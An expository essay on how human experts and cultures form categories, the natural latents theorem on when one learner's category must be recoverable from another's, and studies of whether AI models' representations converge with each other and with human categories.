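The taxonomists made no groups based on practical goals. The landscapers made the most, including street trees, shade trees and ornamental trees. The maintenance workers' main practical group was weed trees, which grow fast, have weak wood and need a lot of upkeep. This group cuts across botanical ones. The experts put the Siberian elm in a weed group 11 times and the American elm once. They put the box elder, a maple, in a weed group 13 times and the sugar maple never.

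Lynch and colleagues report that the taxonomists' sorting correlated 0.97 with the scientific classification. Medin, Ross and colleagues, in *Folkbiology of Freshwater Fish*, give a range of 0.37 to 0.85 for the different types of tree expert. The 0.97 falls outside that range, so the two papers may have used different measures. Both report that the landscapers relied most on practical goals.

When the landscapers judged which trees would share an unfamiliar property, their answers were unrelated to their own sorting, and the maintenance workers' sorting predicted those answers best. The taxonomists' sorting had no weed group, but when Lynch and colleagues asked them how good an example of a tree each species was, they rated weedy trees lower and tall trees higher. A sorting task therefore shows which grouping a person chose on that occasion, and the same person may use others.

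### When expertise leads away from the scientific classification

James Boster and Jeffrey Johnson found in 1989 that novices' groupings of ocean fish were closer to the scientific classification than experienced fishermen's were. Medin and colleagues suggest that the fishermen were using knowledge related to their goals. Novices have little to go on except a fish's appearance, which is a fair guide to its ancestry.

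Among birdwatchers, by contrast, experts' groupings of birds are closer to the scientific classification than novices' are. Birdwatchers mainly want to identify birds, so they practise largely the same distinctions that ornithologists make. Medin and colleagues conclude that expertise brings people closer to the scientific classification when their goals fit it, and takes them further away when their goals call for different groupings.

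Experienced people agreed more often than novices in a study of diatoms, which are microscopic algae with glassy shells. *Quantitative comparison of taxa and taxon concepts in the diatom genus Fragilariopsis* reports that all eight experienced participants gave the same identification for 63% of the images, while all four novices agreed on 51%. Eight people are less likely than four to agree unanimously by chance, so these figures probably understate the benefit of experience. The experienced participants still disagreed about more than a third of the images, though some images came from samples chosen because they were hard to classify.

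People with the same occupation can also have different priorities. *Cultural consensus and intracultural diversity in ethnotaxonomy* reports no consensus within one fishing community in north-east Brazil about which fish are similar. Most people judged similarity by appearance, but some used flavour, market value or how hard a fish is to catch.

Groups can also match scientific taxonomy equally well while reasoning differently. In 1997 Alejandro López and four colleagues compared how Michigan students and Itza' Maya in Guatemala sorted mammals. The Itza' farm and hunt in the forest and know much more about mammals than the students did, yet in both groups' sortings the distances between mammals correlated at about 0.5 with the distances in scientific taxonomy. The students relied heavily on size, while the Itza' used a wider range of bodily and ecological features. The two groups differed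 in both culture and expertise, so the comparison doesn't show which explains the difference in reasoning.

### Two groups of fishermen in Wisconsin

Medin, Ross and colleagues tried to separate culture from expertise by comparing 16 expert Menominee fishermen with 16 expert European-American fishermen from the same part of Wisconsin. The Menominee had fished for 44 years on average and the European Americans for 37.5. Both groups fished in much the same ways. Each person sorted up to 44 local species.

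They agreed about a great deal. A single pattern explained 57% of the variation in their sorting, and everyone followed it to some extent. The groups were also equally close to the scientific classification, with correlations of 0.62 for the majority-culture experts and 0.60 for the Menominee. But they gave quite different reasons for their groups:

| Reason for a group | Majority-culture experts | Menominee experts |
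|---|---|---|
| Biological family or body form | 62% | 33% |
| Use or value to people | 32% | 27% |
| Habitat or other ecology | 6% | 40% |

The majority-culture experts placed trout near other prized game fish, while the Menominee experts placed them near fish that live in the same rivers. Only the Menominee agreed with one another more than the sorting shared by both groups would explain, so they seem to have had that shared way of sorting plus an ecological one.

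The researchers then asked 15 people from each group whether each of 21 species affects each of the others. The Menominee reported a relation in 62% of cases and the majority-culture experts in 46%. The majority-culture experts tended to think of adult fish, so they would mention that northern pike eat walleyes, but not that a large walleye may eat a small pike.

Medin and colleagues infer that both groups knew much the same things, but different things came to mind first. When asked to sort fish by habitat, the two groups gave essentially the same answers. In the original interviews about how fish affect each other, people had 6 to 10 seconds per question. About a year later, the researchers repeated 34 of the pairs of fish, allowing about 30 seconds for each. The majority-culture experts' average rose from 17.3 relations to 29.3, while the Menominee average rose only from 28.3 to 32.6.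 The remaining difference wasn't statistically significant, although with 14 people in each group the study could have missed a modest one.

They attribute this to culture, because the two groups' fishing practices were so similar. But the Menominee cared more about fishing for food and the majority-culture experts more about sport, so this difference in goals could explain some of the result.

### Groups that most people recognise

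People agree most about groups at the level of *oak*, *trout* or *robin*, which anthropologists call folk generics. Ludwig's *Indigenous and Scientific Kinds* cites Jared Diamond's finding that 85% of 110 bird categories used by the Fore people of Papua New Guinea matched scientific ones exactly. Among the Tzeltal Maya of southern Mexico, 61% of folk generics for plants matched scientific species. For animals, estimates ranged from 44% to 92%, depending on the method.

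Agreement is weaker for some broader groups. The Tzeltal divide large fungi into fleshy ones that grow on the ground and ones that grow on trees or rotting wood, which is not how mycologists classify them. The sorting studies mostly test these broader groupings, because the cards already name the species and researchers set aside any species a person doesn't know.

People can also rely on a folk generic without knowing much about it. Coley, Medin and colleagues (1996), in *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought*, asked Northwestern University students questions such as how likely it is that all fish have an enzyme that all trout have, and asked Itza' Maya similar questions about diseases in local species. Both groups readily generalised to all members of a category like *trout* or *oak*, but were much less willing to generalise to all fish or all trees. The students knew little about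 trout, and Coley and colleagues suspect that they relied on language, since a name like "red oak" shows that *oak* is the main category and *red oak* a division of it. Experts and novices may therefore favour the same categories for different reasons.

### Ludwig's account of convergence and divergence

Ludwig uses Slater's idea of a stable property cluster to explain the agreement. In such a cluster, if something has some of the properties, it reliably, though not infallibly, has the rest. Slater compares this to a group of friends. If you see Peg, Quinn and Ralph at the shopping centre, you can expect Sarah and Tim to be there too.

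Ludwig argues that people can classify things alike even when their interests don't overlap, which conventionalists might deny. Suppose an Itza' hunter recognises jaguars by a set of properties that includes their ecological role, and a zoologist by an overlapping set that includes their genes and ancestry. A third person, who only wants to avoid being attacked, uses none of these properties and attends to how dangerous an animal is and what to do on meeting it. All three pick out the same animals, because each set of properties indicates the others.

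When indigenous and scientific categories diverge, Ludwig finds four possible causes:

- The category may not correspond to a cluster. The Tzeltal category *bol lu'* covers mushrooms that are inedible, poisonous or unknown, which have little in common except that nobody can use them.
- One side may not know about the cluster. The Irula of southern India recognised eight species in a genus of grasses where botanists recognised seven. DNA tests showed that the extra one, *sunai pul*, was a separate species.
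- One side may know about the cluster but not find it relevant. The Itza' classify bats with birds, which share wings, light bones and a role in spreading seeds. Zoologists classify by descent, so they don't use this group.
- The cluster may hold only locally. The Tzeltal category *tsa' wakax* covers small brown mushrooms with thin stalks that grow on grassland between June and October. In the highlands where the Tzeltal live, a few of these features predict the others, but they probably don't everywhere.

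More knowledge would not remove all these disagreements. It settled the one about *sunai pul*, because botanists wanted to recognise every species and had missed one. But a zoologist could learn everything the Itza' know about how bats spread seeds and still want to classify by descent. Someone who had studied mushrooms all over the world would stop expecting the features of *tsa' wakax* to go together everywhere, but might still use the category in those highlands.

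Other categories are useful for almost any purpose. Ludwig calls them bottlenecks, Franklin-Hall's term for natural kinds. *Jaguar* is one, because its properties go together wherever jaguars live and both Itza' and zoologists have reasons to care about those properties. Any classifier with similar interests will tend to use the same category.

Which categories count as bottlenecks depends on whose interests we include. If we consider only peoples who group bats with birds, the category containing both is a bottleneck too. Franklin-Hall suggests including those whose aims and abilities are close enough to ours. Ludwig objects that we have no neutral way to measure this closeness, because we would have to decide how much a shared aim matters compared with a difference in ability. This is a serious problem for predicting the categories of a very unfamiliar learner.

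### Learners with other senses and goals

Everyone in these studies had human senses, so some of their agreement may come from those senses and not from the structure of nature. The Wisconsin fishermen rarely grouped the darter, a small fish in the perch family, with its larger relatives. The carp belongs to the minnow family, but they rarely grouped it with minnows because it grows large. Even after decades of fishing, they gave size more weight than scientists do. They were least familiar with some of the smallest fish, which a learner with sharper senses might have noticed.

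Different senses can lead to the same category. Medin and colleagues point out that wood ticks respond to butyric acid, which picks out almost exactly the animals people call mammals. This is a real case of what Ludwig imagines with jaguars, where two classifiers arrive at the same group from completely different evidence. But a tick only needs to find an animal to feed on, so its category supports almost none of the inferences a zoologist would draw from "mammal".

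A learner with other senses and goals is therefore more likely to share our category *jaguar* than our category *weed tree*, because many independent observations lead to *jaguar*, while only people who look after trees need *weed tree*. It might still be able to use *weed tree* when asked. The landscapers and the majority-culture fishermen could both use groupings that weren't their first choice, but they already knew the relevant facts. A learner that didn't know which trees drop branches or block gutters would have to learn that before it could tell which ones people call weeds.

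## Under what conditions must a better learner keep an older category?

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved that under certain conditions one learner can be sure that its category is recoverable from another learner's model, however strange that model is. This is a stronger kind of result than studies of botanists and fishermen can provide, since those can show that people tend to share a category but not that every good learner would have to.

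### Two learners with the same predictions

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to what they will observe. They may still use different latents, which are unobserved variables that a learner uses to explain and predict its observations. If someone keeps rolling a loaded die, Alice might predict later rolls from the die's bias, while Bob predicts them from a record of the first thousand rolls. Quine had argued more generally that theories with the same predictions can have entirely different contents.

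Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers. Bob may use any latent he likes, as long as it accounts for every connection between the observations. Wentworth and Lorell divide the observations into parts, X₁ and X₂, and define two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know the latent, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. The bias of a die mediates between early and late rolls, because someone who knows the bias can't predict late rolls any better by looking at early ones.
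- Redundancy: we can work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is redundant, because any small patch of the bicycle shows it.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. *A visual guide to natural latents* gives the example of a field of tall yellow sunflowers and short red tulips. Height and colour are correlated across the field but not within either species, so species mediates between them. Species is also redundant, since we can identify a plant's species from either its height or its colour alone. A second learner might call the plants "snarks" and "boojums" and put the boundaries at slightly different heights, but would still have the same two groups.

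### Why Bob's model must contain Alice's latent

Suppose that Bob's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, meaning that they are independent once we know it, and that Alice's is redundant, meaning that we can read it from either X₁ or X₂ alone. If Alice's latent could still be either *a* or *b* given some value of Bob's, then X₁ could indicate *a* and X₂ could indicate *b*. By independence, both could happen at once. But X₁ and X₂ must always indicate the same value, because each reveals Alice's latent. Bob's latent must therefore determine Alice's, and in general a mediator determines anything that we can read from each part separately.

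Alice also can't get the guarantee without redundancy. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, which mediates trivially because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent would then have to be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent would have to be a function of that too. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's latent also mediates, so it carries the guarantee only if it is a natural latent.

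This requirement is strict because the guarantee covers every possible Bob. A category that fails the conditions may still appear in the model of a Bob who resembles Alice. For example, two people who look after street trees can share the category *weed tree* whether or not it is a natural latent.

### The error bound and a coin

Few real categories meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure how far a latent falls short, in bits. The result of a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, or entropy, and a known result has none. Write Λ for Bob's latent and Λ′ for Alice's. Let ε_med be the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once we know Λ, and let ε_red be the most uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after we look at either part alone. Then the uncertainty about Alice's latent, for someone who knows Bob's, is

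H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* proves this in a few lines, using standard facts about information. The argument is roughly as follows:

H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁, Λ)

I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₂, Λ)

Here I stands for mutual information, the average amount by which learning one variable reduces our uncertainty about another. The first line splits the uncertainty about Λ′ into the part that learning X₁ would remove and the part that would remain. The second line holds because X₂ nearly determines Λ′, so X₁ can carry little information about Λ′ that isn't also information about X₂. The two H terms on the right are each at most ε_red, and I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) is ε_med.

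Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch tells us its own majority exactly, and the second lets us guess it with 0.058 bits of uncertainty left on average. The bound is therefore

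0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

compared with one bit for someone who knows nothing about the coin. Since only one of the two readings has any error, we can count 0.058 once instead of twice. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits.

These are averages, so the average error can be small even with near-total ignorance about a few cases. The majority is almost certain for most coins, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from coins within about three percentage points of even.

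The majority is redundant but isn't a natural latent, because it mediates badly. After 900 heads in the first batch, we should expect about 900 in the second, and knowing only that most flips were heads leaves out most of that information. The bias comes much closer to being a natural latent. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* makes the same point about a die, whose bias each batch of 1,000 rolls determines "to reasonable precision". We couldn't distinguish a bias of 0.7000 from one of 0.7001 with a batch that size. A learner can ignore such small differences because they hardly affect its predictions.

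### Why temperature qualifies

In a gas that has settled to an even temperature in a sealed container, let X₁ and X₂ be the exact states of the molecules in two separate regions. A cubic millimetre of ordinary air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules, so their average energy gives the temperature to within about two millionths of a degree. Temperature is redundant because we can work it out from either region alone. It also mediates between the regions, because collisions scramble the other details. Once we know the temperature, we can learn practically nothing about the molecules in one region by examining those in the other.

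Any learner that can explain how the two regions are related must therefore have the temperature somewhere in its model, even if it has no word for it. Physicists have changed the definition of temperature several times, but for a gas like this, each definition picks out a quantity we can determine from any region.

Whether temperature is a natural latent depends on the choice of regions. Estimating temperature from the energy of a single molecule gives a typical error of about 80%, so temperature is not a natural latent over single molecules. If one end of the container is hotter than the other, no single temperature can be read from both ends, and a learner would need a temperature for each place.

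### Separating dolphins from fish

Take 100 sea animals with the same body outline, of which 95 are fish with gills and five are dolphins. Someone who knows only their outlines puts them all in one category, which we can call *swimmers*. Later, someone finds out which of them breathe air and which give milk:

| | Gives milk | Doesn't give milk |
|---|---|---|
| Breathes air | 5 | 0 |
| Doesn't breathe air | 0 | 95 |

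If *swimmer* mediated between the two features, then among swimmers, breathing air would tell us nothing about milk. In fact it tells us everything. *A visual guide to natural latents* measures such a failure by the mutual information that remains once we know the category. Here that is

0.05 × log₂(0.05 ÷ 0.05²) + 0.95 × log₂(0.95 ÷ 0.95²)

= 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.074 ≈ 0.29 bits

The figure is low only because dolphins are rare. With 50 dolphins and 50 fish it would be one bit.

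Splitting the category into *fish* and *dolphins* fixes the failure. Breathing and milk don't vary within either new category, so they share no information there, and either feature alone is enough to identify an animal's category. The split is therefore an exact natural latent over the two features. Splitting the swimmers by something unrelated, such as colour, would have left all 0.29 bits of shared information.

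To see what happens to *swimmer*, we can add five cows, so that the animals no longer all have the same outline. Let X₁ be the front half of the body and X₂ the back half. Swimmers have fins or flippers in front and a tail fin behind, while cows have legs at both ends. We can tell whether an animal is a swimmer from either half alone, so *swimmer* is redundant. A learner with the categories *fish*, *dolphin* and *cow* can account for the connection between the two halves, so the theorem applies to it. The learner can recover *swimmer* as the union of *fish* and *dolphin*.

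Suppose another learner models only breathing and milk, not body outline. It has two categories, one with the 95 fish and one with the ten mammals. No union of these gives the 100 swimmers. If the learner knows only that an animal is a mammal, it has an even chance of guessing correctly whether the animal is a swimmer. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the learner's categories don't mediate between the front and back halves, since flippers in front still predict a tail fin behind among its mammals. The theorem guarantees that a learner will keep *swimmer* only when the learner has to predict what *swimmer* was good for predicting.

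The dolphins showed that *swimmer* left something unexplained, but swimmers were still just as easy to recognise. The undivided concept of heat had a worse problem because a thermometer and melting ice gave conflicting readings of it, as the cup and the bath showed. The concept therefore wasn't redundant, and the theorem didn't guarantee that it would survive in later physics.

### Recoverable and basic categories

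A category is recoverable if a learner's model contains enough information to work it out. It is basic if the learner has a variable for it and reasons with that variable. The theorem guarantees only that a natural latent is recoverable. If Bob stored the state of every molecule in one region of gas, he would have enough information to calculate the temperature, but he might never do so.

The calculation could also be difficult. The temperature would still be a function of Bob's latent even if he stored it in a cipher. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that learners would have to do "the hard work of figuring out which words refer to natural latents". Their theorem rules out one reason translation might fail, which is that the other learner lacks the information.

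Many human categories also have parts or belong to larger categories. Sam Eisenstat designed his theory of condensation for such cases. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) illustrates it with 36 points on a plane, which form four clusters in two groups. One model might have a variable for the centre of each group, one for the centre of each cluster, and one for the shape that all the clusters share. Another might put everything in a single variable. Eisenstat scores a model by how much information we have to look up to reconstruct any subset of the points. The single-variable model scores badly on small subsets, because we have to look up the whole variable to reconstruct even one point.

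If two models both get perfect scores, they agree on each latent taken together with all the latents above it in the hierarchy. The theorem about natural latents is the special case with only one shared latent. With several levels, the guarantee for each latent on its own is weaker. Suppose a group is centred at 10 and one of its clusters at 12. Alice stores the cluster's position as 12, while Bob stores it as 2, its distance from the group's centre. Bob has to add the group's centre, 10, to his 2 to recover Alice's 12. Similarly, one learner could store *dolphin* as a single variable, while another represents it as the overlap of *mammal* and *swimmer*.

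Perfect scores require each observation alone to determine every latent above it, which is at least as demanding as redundancy. Few people have tried the theory on realistic examples, and *Research directions in condensation* asks for better-developed ones. Harwood (2026) found the original paper hard to follow and published a detailed explanation of the basic definitions, *Condensation*, as recently as November.

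### Where the assumptions fail

Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two learners assign the same probabilities to the observations, but new evidence often changes those probabilities. Before anyone examined a dolphin closely, people might have expected all 100 animals to have gills. A learner who has examined the dolphins disagrees with the older learner about breathing, so the theorem can't guarantee any category based on it. But Wentworth and Lorell allow the learners to disagree about other things, so this disagreement doesn't affect what follows from their agreement about outlines.

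The old category can survive even more disagreement than this. The proof that a mediator determines anything redundant uses only the new learner's own probabilities. The new learner can therefore still recover *swimmer* if it can read the category from each half of the body and account for how the halves are related. For a learner that could calculate every collision in a gas, temperature might no longer explain everything the two regions have in common, but the learner could still read the temperature from either region.

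Evidence that makes a category harder to infer from what we observe is more damaging. *A visual guide to natural latents* points out that if someone painted every tulip blue, we would have to change our model of the field, but we could still tell the species apart by colour, using a new rule. If someone painted half the tulips yellow, colour would no longer reveal the species, and *tulip* would stop being a natural latent over height and colour.

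Sometimes no natural latent exists. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ become independent once we know something we could learn from either one alone. The heights of fathers and sons don't meet this condition. If they follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.5, they share about 0.2 bits, but no division of fathers into "tall" and "short" would let us tell a father's group from his son's height with certainty. Jadeite poses a similar problem because it grades continuously into kosmochlor.

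Psychologists face this problem when they explain people's scores on several tests by an underlying factor, such as general ability. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, treats these factor models as a minimal version of neural networks that learn representations. The factors remain indeterminate even when we know how many there are and have removed the more obvious ambiguities. For example, if five tests each correlate 0.7 with a single factor, two sets of factor scores that fit the data equally well can correlate as weakly as 0.66. With 50 such tests the minimum rises to 0.96, because together they determine the factor much more closely.

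Wentworth and Lorell have also studied a weaker form of redundancy that might hold more often. It requires only that once we know X₁, X₂ adds no information about the latent, and vice versa. A comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives the example of a room whose temperature affects both whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. If both depend on the same threshold, after looking at the mirror you learn nothing more about the temperature from your skin. You still don't know the exact temperature, but you know which side of the threshold it is on, and that fact is a natural latent in the strict sense.

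They conjectured that a strict natural latent exists, at least approximately, wherever a weaker one does. They published a proof in August 2025, found that one step was invalid, and published a new proof in August 2026. The theorem about translation doesn't depend on this result, because it uses only the strict definition, but the new proof makes it easier to find cases where the theorem applies.

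The learners must also agree on how to divide the world into observations. We learn very little about a die's bias from one roll but a lot from 500, so the bias is much closer to a natural latent over two batches of 500 than over 1,000 single rolls. Wentworth and Lorell recommend using large batches for this reason. But a learner with different senses might not divide its evidence as we do. One that knew animals only by their DNA would have no front and back halves to compare, so we couldn't use the theorem to determine whether it could recover *swimmer*.

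### When finer distinctions become cheap

A natural latent contains the least information that can mediate between the observations, since every other mediator determines it. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect learners to represent natural latents when they are "bandwidth-limited", meaning that they have to pass their predictions through a narrow channel. People have limited memories, and a word like "dolphin" is a compact summary. A learner with more capacity would have less need for such summaries, so it might be able to recover our basic categories without using them as basic categories itself.

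But it would have another reason to keep them. A natural latent also contains all the information that every part of the evidence provides on its own. A learner that can't be sure any particular sensor will work therefore has reason to track natural latents, however much memory it has.

*Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* describes the trade-off as one between how much a latent tells us about each observation and how much information it takes to store. We can write this as a score,

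(total information about the observations) − price × (entropy of the latent)

where the price is how much prediction the learner must give up to store one bit. Distinguishing dolphins from fish takes 0.29 bits per animal. It provides 0.29 bits about breathing and another 0.29 about milk, so if these are the only features that matter, the distinction is worth storing at any price below 2. If it also settled eight other features that were just as uncertain, it would be worth storing at any price below 10. A distinction that predicts only one thing, such as which animals have a particular scar, is worth storing only below a price of 1. As storage gets cheaper, a learner should therefore add the distinctions that predict many things first and the more specialised ones later.

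A learner that adds categories doesn't always subdivide the old ones. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, studies how accurately we can describe something with a limited amount of information. Suppose a learner has to record the lengths of six fish, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 cm, with the smallest average squared error. With two categories, it should separate the three shortest fish from the three longest. With three, it should pair 10 with 20, 30 with 40, and 50 with 60, for an average squared error of 25. Keeping the old boundary and splitting one side gives at least 41.7. The middle pair crosses the old boundary, so the learner can't recover the original "short" category by combining new ones. With six categories, one for each length, it can recover every earlier grouping.

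If the lengths are instead 10, 20, 30, 110, 120 and 130 cm, the best pair of categories again separates the three shortest fish from the three longest. This time, a learner that adds a third category should split one of the old ones, because any category that includes both a 30 cm fish and a 110 cm fish has a very large error. No matter how many more categories it adds, the old category "short" will still be made up of one or more of its categories.

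## As AI models grow more capable, do their categories become more human?

The theorem about natural latents covers only learners that meet its conditions, but researchers can also study existing AI models. These have improved greatly in a few years, and many come in several sizes, so we can measure whether the larger or more accurate ones group things more like people do.

### Comparing a model's categories with a person's

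Most current AI models are neural networks, which are programs with millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, that are adjusted during training. A network turns each word or picture into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Roughly speaking, the network handles items with similar vectors alike.

Researchers can ask a language model to sort or rate words, as they would ask a person, or they can examine the vectors it uses to represent them. One common method, representational similarity analysis, measures the distances between the same items for two learners and correlates the two sets, as researchers did with fishermen's groupings and the scientific classification. The learners' vectors can have different numbers of dimensions because the method compares only distances.

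Suppose two learners arrange four animals along a line. The first puts the sparrow at 0, the robin at 1, the trout at 10 and the salmon at 12. The second puts them at 0, 3, 7 and 8.

| Pair | Distance for first learner | Distance for second learner |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow and robin | 1 | 3 |
| Trout and salmon | 2 | 1 |
| Robin and trout | 9 | 4 |
| Sparrow and trout | 10 | 7 |
| Robin and salmon | 11 | 5 |
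| Sparrow and salmon | 12 | 8 |

If we rank the distances in each column, the two rankings correlate at 0.89. A different measure, mutual nearest neighbours, ignores the size of the distances and counts how many of each item's closest neighbours the learners have in common. On this measure the learners score 1, the maximum, because both put the sparrow next to the robin and the trout next to the salmon. But the first learner places the two birds half as far apart as the two fish, while the second places them three times as far apart as the fish. Whether AI models are converging therefore depends partly on which kind of agreement we measure.

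### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a single statistical model of reality. The title refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Huh and colleagues regard pictures and text as two kinds of shadow, and argue that a good enough learner could work out the same world from either.

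Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision networks and found that those that did well on more tasks resembled one another more. They then compared vision networks with language models by giving the vision networks pictures from Wikipedia, giving the language models the captions, and checking whether the same items ended up as neighbours. The better a language model was at predicting text, the better it matched the vision networks. But the highest score was only 0.16, meaning about 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours were the same. Chance would give about 0.01. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or real disagreement.

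They offer three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, a larger network is more likely to be able to find the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also prove convergence for an idealised world, in which a learner measures the similarity of two things by how often they occur together:

similarity of *a* and *b* = log [P(*a* and *b*) ÷ (P(*a*) × P(*b*))]

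Suppose 10% of photographs show the sea, 10% show sand and 5% show both. Chance alone would put them together in 1% of photographs, so they occur together five times as often as expected. A learner that saw only captions would get the same ratio if each caption mentioned everything in the picture. But people leave out what seems obvious. Suppose they always mention the sea, but mention sand in only a fifth of the pictures that show both, and in all the pictures that show sand without the sea. Then 6% of captions mention sand and 1% mention both. The ratio falls from 5 to about 1.7, and sand and sea look much less closely related. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof requires pictures and text to carry the same information. In their test, more detailed captions improved the match.

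### What the models agree about

Some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that when samples are limited, longer vectors raise some similarity scores even if two networks have nothing in common. Networks also process their input in layers, and researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Larger models tend to have longer vectors and more layers, so they score higher by chance.

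To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues recalculated the scores many times with the captions shuffled so they no longer matched the pictures, and counted only the part of the real score that exceeded what shuffling could produce. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction lowered the correlation between the language model's quality and centred kernel alignment (CKA), a standard measure of overall similarity, from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that better models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the items are.

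You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected that this comparison changes two things at once, because the neighbour measure considers only close neighbours and also ignores how far away they are. They therefore devised a global measure that also ignores distance. For each model, it connects all the items with the shortest possible set of links, then counts how many links two models share. Our two learners would share all three links: sparrow to robin, robin to trout and trout to salmon. After the correction for chance, more capable models still agreed more on both these links and neighbours. The trend flattened as the distances were required to match more closely. So the agreement extends beyond close neighbours, but it concerns which things are related rather than how strongly.

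A more damaging objection is that the original test was too easy. It used 1,024 pictures, so a photograph's nearest neighbours might be only vaguely like it. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, give the example of a car. In a small collection, vision and language models may pick the same neighbour because there are few other cars. In a large one, the vision model's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make.

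When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that vision and language models had in common fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. That is still thousands of times the chance level, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models stayed far more alike under the same test. Agreement between vision and language held steady only when the neighbourhood grew with the collection, to 1% of all items. Captions of several hundred words didn't close the gap, because the gains stopped at between 100 and 250 words. The measure used by You and colleagues is open to the same objection, because the shortest links also depend on what else is in the collection.

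Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the original trend had continued, using 55 language models. When they measured capability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent models matched vision networks no better than the models at the top of the original trend had. When they used tests closer to predicting text, the trend partly continued. However, they kept the vision networks fixed, and better ones might have allowed a closer match.

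On this evidence, a learner trained only on text and one trained only on images will probably both have the category *car*, but they will divide cars into kinds differently. Similarly, people agree more on the categories *oak* and *trout* than on how to arrange them.

Researchers can also look for agreement between individual neurons, the units in a network that respond more strongly to some inputs than to others. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) searched for "Rosetta neurons", pairs of units in separately trained models that respond to the same inputs and match each other better than they match any other unit. Across models with 80 million to 30 billion parameters, the number of these shared neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times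 as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction drops to about 40% of what it was.

The shared neurons also responded to a narrower range of inputs as models grew, and more of them specialised in subjects such as computer code and mathematics. Larger models may still share most of their categories, even though they share a smaller fraction of their neurons. Dravid and colleagues explain the shrinking fraction by supposing that all the models have the same features, that the most useful features each get their own neuron, and that each model mixes the rest together in its own way. Two models could then share a category that no single neuron in either of them represents. The results suggest that larger models add specialised distinctions to the shared categories, much as a learner would with more storage.

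Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, doubt that there is one best representation to converge on. *Umwelt* is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the part of the world that an animal can sense and act on. Bosch and colleagues argue that learners agree where their senses, goals and surroundings overlap, and that a bee with more brain capacity and more data still wouldn't see as people do. Both sides can explain why models agree, but if Huh and colleagues are right, the disagreements should fade as models improve, whereas if Bosch and colleagues are right, they should partly persist. The levelling off that Koepke and colleagues found fits Bosch and colleagues' view better, though a few years of models can't settle the question.

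### Language models compared with people

Models could converge with each other on categories that no person uses, so researchers also need to compare models' categories with people's. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) took 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, from psychology experiments of the 1970s. They had a computer divide each model's vectors for these items into as many clusters as there were categories. They then scored how well the clusters matched the categories, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match.

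More than 40 language models, with between 300 million and 72 billion parameters, all did better than chance. Their best layers averaged about 0.55. Size made little difference. BERT, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters in the version tested, scored 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times larger. Word2Vec, an older program that learns only from which words occur near each other, came close to the modern models.

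The models matched people much less closely within categories. People rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a bat, and a chair as a better example of furniture than most other things. For most models, the correlation with such ratings was below 0.2.

Shani and colleagues also compared how efficiently the two sets of categories summarise the items. Their score adds two quantities, and a lower total means greater efficiency. The first is how much information, in bits, we gain about an item's identity by knowing its category. If eight items form two groups of four, knowing the group narrows eight possibilities to four, which is one bit. Four groups of two would give two bits. The second quantity is how spread out the items in each group are. The models' clusters had lower scores than people's categories, and Shani and colleagues suggest that people accept some inefficiency in return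 for flexibility.

That may be true, but the comparison favours the models. The spread is a distance between the model's own vectors, and the clustering method chooses groups that keep this spread small. People's categories, which nobody designed for those vectors, were very unlikely to score better. The score also leaves out what people use the categories for. Comparing boundaries is therefore more informative than comparing efficiency.

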